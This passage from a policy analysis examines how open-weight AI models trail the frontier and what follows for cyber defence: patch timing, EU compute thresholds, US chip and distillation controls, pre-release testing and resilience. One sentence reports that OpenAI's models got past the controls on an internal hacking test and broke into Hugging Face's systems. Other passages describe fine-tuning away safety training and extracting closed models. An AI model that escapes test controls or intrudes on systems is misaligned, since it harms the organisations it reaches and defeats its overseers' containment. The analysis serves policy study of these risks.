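where f is the time needed to find and confirm the flaw, w the time to write a fix, u the time users take to install it, and L the lag, here 143 days.

Installing the fix is often the slowest stage. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They may well take longer over flaws that seem less urgent. Suppose that finding and confirming a flaw takes 30 days, writing the fix takes 14 and installing it takes 90. The total is 134 days, nine fewer than the 143-day lag. If the maintainer instead needs 90 days to write the fix, the usual limit before a finder makes a flaw public, the total is 210 days and the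 repair comes 67 days too late.

The head start still cuts that system's exposure to attackers with such a model from 210 days to 67. But attackers in the autumn hit hundreds of organisations within days of learning about a flaw, so 67 days may be as dangerous as 210. A head start therefore helps a system mainly when its repair time is shorter than the lag.

Typical times also hide the slowest users. If half of the systems that still lack a fix install it in each 90-day period, the share still vulnerable t days after its release is

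s = 2^(−t/90)

In the faster example, the fix comes out on day 44, leaving 99 days before the window closes. By then, about 47% of systems would still be vulnerable. Those systems may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because attackers can learn from the published fix. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not patched.

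So far, VulnCheck has found attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. One was in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*). VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the most useful flaws in time, or if attackers had plenty of easier targets.

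The 143 days were long enough for browsers and cloud services, where one company writes the fix and can install it for most users automatically. They were probably too short for several other kinds of system:

- Open-source programs with few volunteers, where reports can wait months for someone to read them.
- Devices with software built in. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Its makers have fixed it, but each device maker must then produce an update and persuade owners to install it.
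- Control systems in factories, power stations and hospitals, which operators often cannot stop for an update without months of planning.
- Old products whose makers no longer support them, for which no fix will ever come.

The mismatch is worse in biology, where Toner's suggestions include a universal flu vaccine and better disease monitoring. These would take years, so a five-month head start would achieve little unless the work had begun long before.

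Owners of systems that are slow to patch can still use a short head start to add other protections. Besides regular updates, UK AISI recommends strict access controls and thorough logging. Anthropic also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An organisation can often introduce these protections within weeks, even around a machine it cannot update.

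Defenders could also have started sooner. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was already notably better at hacking than earlier models. If software makers had started preparing then, they would have had about 200 days before GLM-5.3's release, almost enough for the slow maintainer in the example.

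## Laws and controls aimed at the frontier

Most laws and controls on advanced AI are based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities appear first in a few very expensive models. If that is true, governments can place duties on the handful of companies that build those models, or limit sales of the chips used to train them, without watching everyone who uses AI. A follower who adapts an existing model does not pay to build one, so these measures affect followers mostly indirectly, by changing which models they can get and when.

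| Measure | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | In force, with fines possible since August |
| EU modifier rule | Changing a model with over a third of its original training compute | Non-binding guidance on the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January, but a Senate draft would override state AI laws |
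| US chip controls | Exporting advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force, but looser for some chips since January |
| US remote-access rule | Supplying a lot of computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad | In force since 19 November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Extracting capabilities from closed American models | Still a bill in mid-November |

### Duties that depend on training compute

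The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI for any model above the threshold.

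A common rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Leading developers often use more than that, so the stricter duties probably apply to it.

The EU AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk probably would not have applied automatically to DeepSeek-R1. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. Yet R1 was only 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but by then followers may already have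 downloaded it.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ by 2026. If it falls tenfold every year, the capability takes 10²², below the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes, but whether it should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. Raising it would keep the stricter duties on the few companies at the frontier, while lowering it would keep them on any model with a given dangerous capability and so extend them to more and more developers. Toner described the same choice, between governing the frontier and governing a fixed capability.

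California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has a threshold ten times as high. Developers above it must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross this threshold only if trained on 160 trillion tokens, so the strongest open model probably falls below it. Developers count the computing they use for fine-tuning but not computing done by others, so a follower who fine-tunes a frontier model does not have to count what the original developer used.

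A federal law may override SB 53. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws. In exchange, their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but it would do little to stop a company publishing them from China.

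### When a modifier becomes responsible

A follower who modifies a model can, in principle, become subject to a provider's duties under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They presume a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who cannot estimate the original compute should instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

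Harmful fine-tuning takes far less than a third of a model's original training. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, that third would have been about 600 times as long as the longest attack.

The fallback figure is also far out of reach for most followers. If one of Nvidia's B300 chips sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a third of 10²⁵ operations takes about 930,000 chip-hours. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so this would cost about $6.7 million. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million, who could have stayed well below the fallback figure.

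Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing power. He cites an experiment in which ten training examples compromised a model's safety training for under $0.20.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because the amount of compute used does not show whether a change is harmful. A museum that trains a model to write exhibit labels may well use more compute than someone who removes a model's refusals. The Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary businesses could adapt models freely.

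Even above the threshold, a modifier only has to document the changes and the new training data. These duties apply only to modifiers who place the modified model on the EU market, which a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service has no need to do.

### Chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has changed course several times. A January 2025 rule would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the government replaced its presumption of refusing licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On 31 May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, reminded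 exporters that they also needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China (BIS 2026).

Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. BIS (2026) says the rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

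According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

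The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier.

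Fine-tuning takes far less compute. By the same arithmetic, 760 H100s could train a model with Kimi K3's active parameters on 6.4 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of R1's fine-tuning data, in under four hours. The rule therefore restricts companies that build large models far more than those that adapt them. It also applies only to customers from embargoed countries, so it doesn't cover most criminal groups.

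Chip controls can still delay followers by delaying the models they adapt. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Suppose a new open model is L₀ months behind the frontier on its release day and its developer replaces it every T months. The average lag is then

L = L₀ + T/2

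If L₀ is 2 months, roughly Kimi K3.1 Pro's figure, increasing T from 6 to 12 months would raise the average lag from 5 months to 8, and the lag just before each new release from 8 months to 14. Defenders would gain useful time, but only if no other developer published a comparable model between releases.

Other developers probably would. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, but on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If that is true, a shortage of chips has led the company to build more efficient models as well as delaying its largest one. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast from anonymous sources, and it assumes a complete cut-off that has not happened.

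The effect also depends on enforcement. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, some of the computing behind Kimi K3 violated existing rules. Gomes also describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s before American prosecutors dismantled it in 2025.

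The November rule formally removed the 2025 controls on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced. Those controls had exempted published weights, so they would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open model.

### Measures against distillation

According to CNAS, the White House's April 2026 memorandum on distillation previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves against it and to hold the foreign groups behind it accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act a day earlier.

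The bill would have the government assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible. The government could then sanction them or put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The bill has made little visible progress since April. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on countering distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

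The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers only closed, American-owned models. It might apply to a Chinese company that distils Claude, but it would not apply to a gang that downloads that company's model or to another developer that distils its published weights, because neither has taken anything from an American company.

Critics want the bill to be narrower. SUN MEDIA's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes concern that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. The critics suggest penalising only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and requiring a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list so that the government does not simply repeat accusations from the accused's competitors.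 They also want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research.

Proving a distillation case could be difficult. CNAS points out that cloud companies also sell access to American models and may promise customers not to share their prompts or the model's answers with its developer. If a distiller spreads its requests across several providers, each has only part of the evidence, and privacy and legal constraints limit what the providers can tell one another.

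Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defences alone will never stop distillation, because a company that gets caught loses very little. It proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then creating a dedicated sanctions programme, and cutting the companies off from the American financial system only if they continue. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace.

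Z.ai's record casts doubt on the first of those steps. The United States put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, yet in 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, each probably the strongest open model for hacking when it came out. Technical defences may be working better than Just Security expected. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is the first reported sign that blocking distillation has slowed a major Chinese model, though it rests on one anonymous account.

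### Keeping the focus on the frontier

None of these measures directly covers a follower who quietly fine-tunes a downloaded model. Supporters can reply that the measures don't need to, because every adapted model starts from one that a well-funded developer trained, and only a few companies can train a strong one. Slowing those companies, or the Chinese developers just behind them, delays when everyone else gets the capability. Hansen defends the distillation bill on these grounds, as a way to gain time to make American models safer.

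Legal duties on frontier companies could be worth having for the early warning alone, even if they never affected followers. If a company must test its newest model for hacking ability and report what it finds, defenders learn what open models may be able to do some months later. Mythos Preview provided such a warning 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

Much of the harm so far did not require a frontier model. The attackers whom the NCSC described in November used cheap open models and resold accounts against familiar weaknesses, and no rule for the next frontier model would have stopped them. A developer behind the frontier can also improve a particular skill quickly, as Z.ai did when it more than doubled its model's exploit-writing scores without training a new base model.

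Supporters can reasonably answer that frontier rules target the most dangerous capabilities, not everyday crime, and that a few months' warning is better than none. But on this view, someone else must deal with capabilities that have already spread.

### Testing what fine-tuning could draw out

Governments or developers could instead test open models before release, on the assumption that someone will remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that open models need such tests because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and a good defence can only make this harder. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

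A conventional safety test can miss this danger. GLM-5.2 refused none of the non-profit SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused as often as Claude, a follower could have trained the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

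Tse and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. A developer estimates the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, then considers who could use the result, in what settings, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights gives the model to all users at once, from people who run it unchanged to teams with resources like the developer's own. This is one reason the framework sets more cautious thresholds for open models.

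The outcome is a green, yellow or red rating. Green allows full release, yellow calls for restricted or gradual release, and red means suspending release. Stronger models need more testing. Models well below the frontier need only simple checks, while an open model that surpassed the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

Under the framework, developers should also retest a model whenever they change its post-training or its ability to use tools. This would cover a model like GLM-5.3, which had the same base model as GLM-5.2. A rule that applied only to new base models, or only above a compute threshold, could miss it.

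*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a similar proposal, in which openness would depend on demonstrated safety. The main weakness, which the paper also identifies, is that there is no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A single careless release is enough to undermine this approach, and American rules can do little to prevent one while most of the leading open models are Chinese. According to The Next Web, Chinese rules concentrate on political content and social stability rather than catastrophic misuse. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly covered only closed models.

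Few companies can publish a model close to the frontier, however, so an agreement among a small number of them would cover most of the danger. Z.ai helped write the framework and briefly delayed GLM-5.3, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer might join. The EU can already demand risk assessments from developers that offer large open models there. The weaker point is that Tse and colleagues let the developer weigh these factors together, and a developer that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to choose green.

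### Leaving open models free

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls on an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in after American models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. The case is close to an ideal example for people who want to leave open models unrestricted, because the attack came from closed frontier models and an open model from a follower helped contain it.

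Gomes adds that restriction may move the problem instead of solving it. If people cannot get capable models legally, he expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they do. Countries without their own computing infrastructure would suffer most. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs.

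Gomes favors some governance of open models, with the safeguards built into hardware. Chips could verify what kind of training people run on them, and an international body would play a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He acknowledges that chips already in use would lack such features, and a few hundred of them are enough for a great deal of fine-tuning.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is also an unusually capable defender, with AI engineers on staff and the hardware to run a large model. Its experience shows that an open model can help such an organisation, but is weak evidence that a typical hospital would gain as much from GLM-5.2 as the gang attacking it.

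Supporters of open models can answer that the hospital relies on specialists, who need tools that won't refuse their requests in an emergency. Vetted access to closed models could meet that need without giving attackers the same tools, but in October Anthropic's safeguards still blocked most simulated attack tasks at the access level meant for defensive work. Until vetted-access programmes improve, open models will remain valuable to defenders.

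Restrictions can push some activity out of sight and still reduce the total, which makes it harder to argue that they only move the problem. Some chips reach China illegally and some distillers get past the safeguards, but Z.ai's flagship model is late and Moonshot expects delays.

### Putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it becomes. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

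Resilience is attractive against followers because it doesn't depend on controlling which models they use. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a closed model, a downloaded one or none. It can do so even if the model fell below a compute threshold or came from a country that ignores American rules. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports resilience more directly than any other approach.

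But their premise that organisations are slow to change applies to hospitals, water companies and software maintainers as well as to armies. If Horowitz is right about small, nimble groups, attackers may adopt new AI sooner than the institutions that need to defend against it. Open-source maintainers left unfixed most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, even with the head start from Project Glasswing.

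Protections such as multi-factor authentication take less work than repairing thousands of flaws. Slow adaptation is also a reason to begin early, because waiting until a capability reaches open models leaves the least time.

Resilience is also hard to fund. A law aimed at frontier AI can place its costs on a few rich companies, but resilience requires spending by thousands of organisations, many of which can't tell which attacks they are preventing. Governments could pay for some of it and require AI companies to contribute.

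Tse and colleagues suggest another connection between the two approaches by making their release threshold depend partly on how much harm society can absorb. Under that threshold, a developer might have to delay releasing an open model until hospitals have improved their defences. Nobody has shown, however, how a developer in Beijing would measure the readiness of hospitals in other countries.
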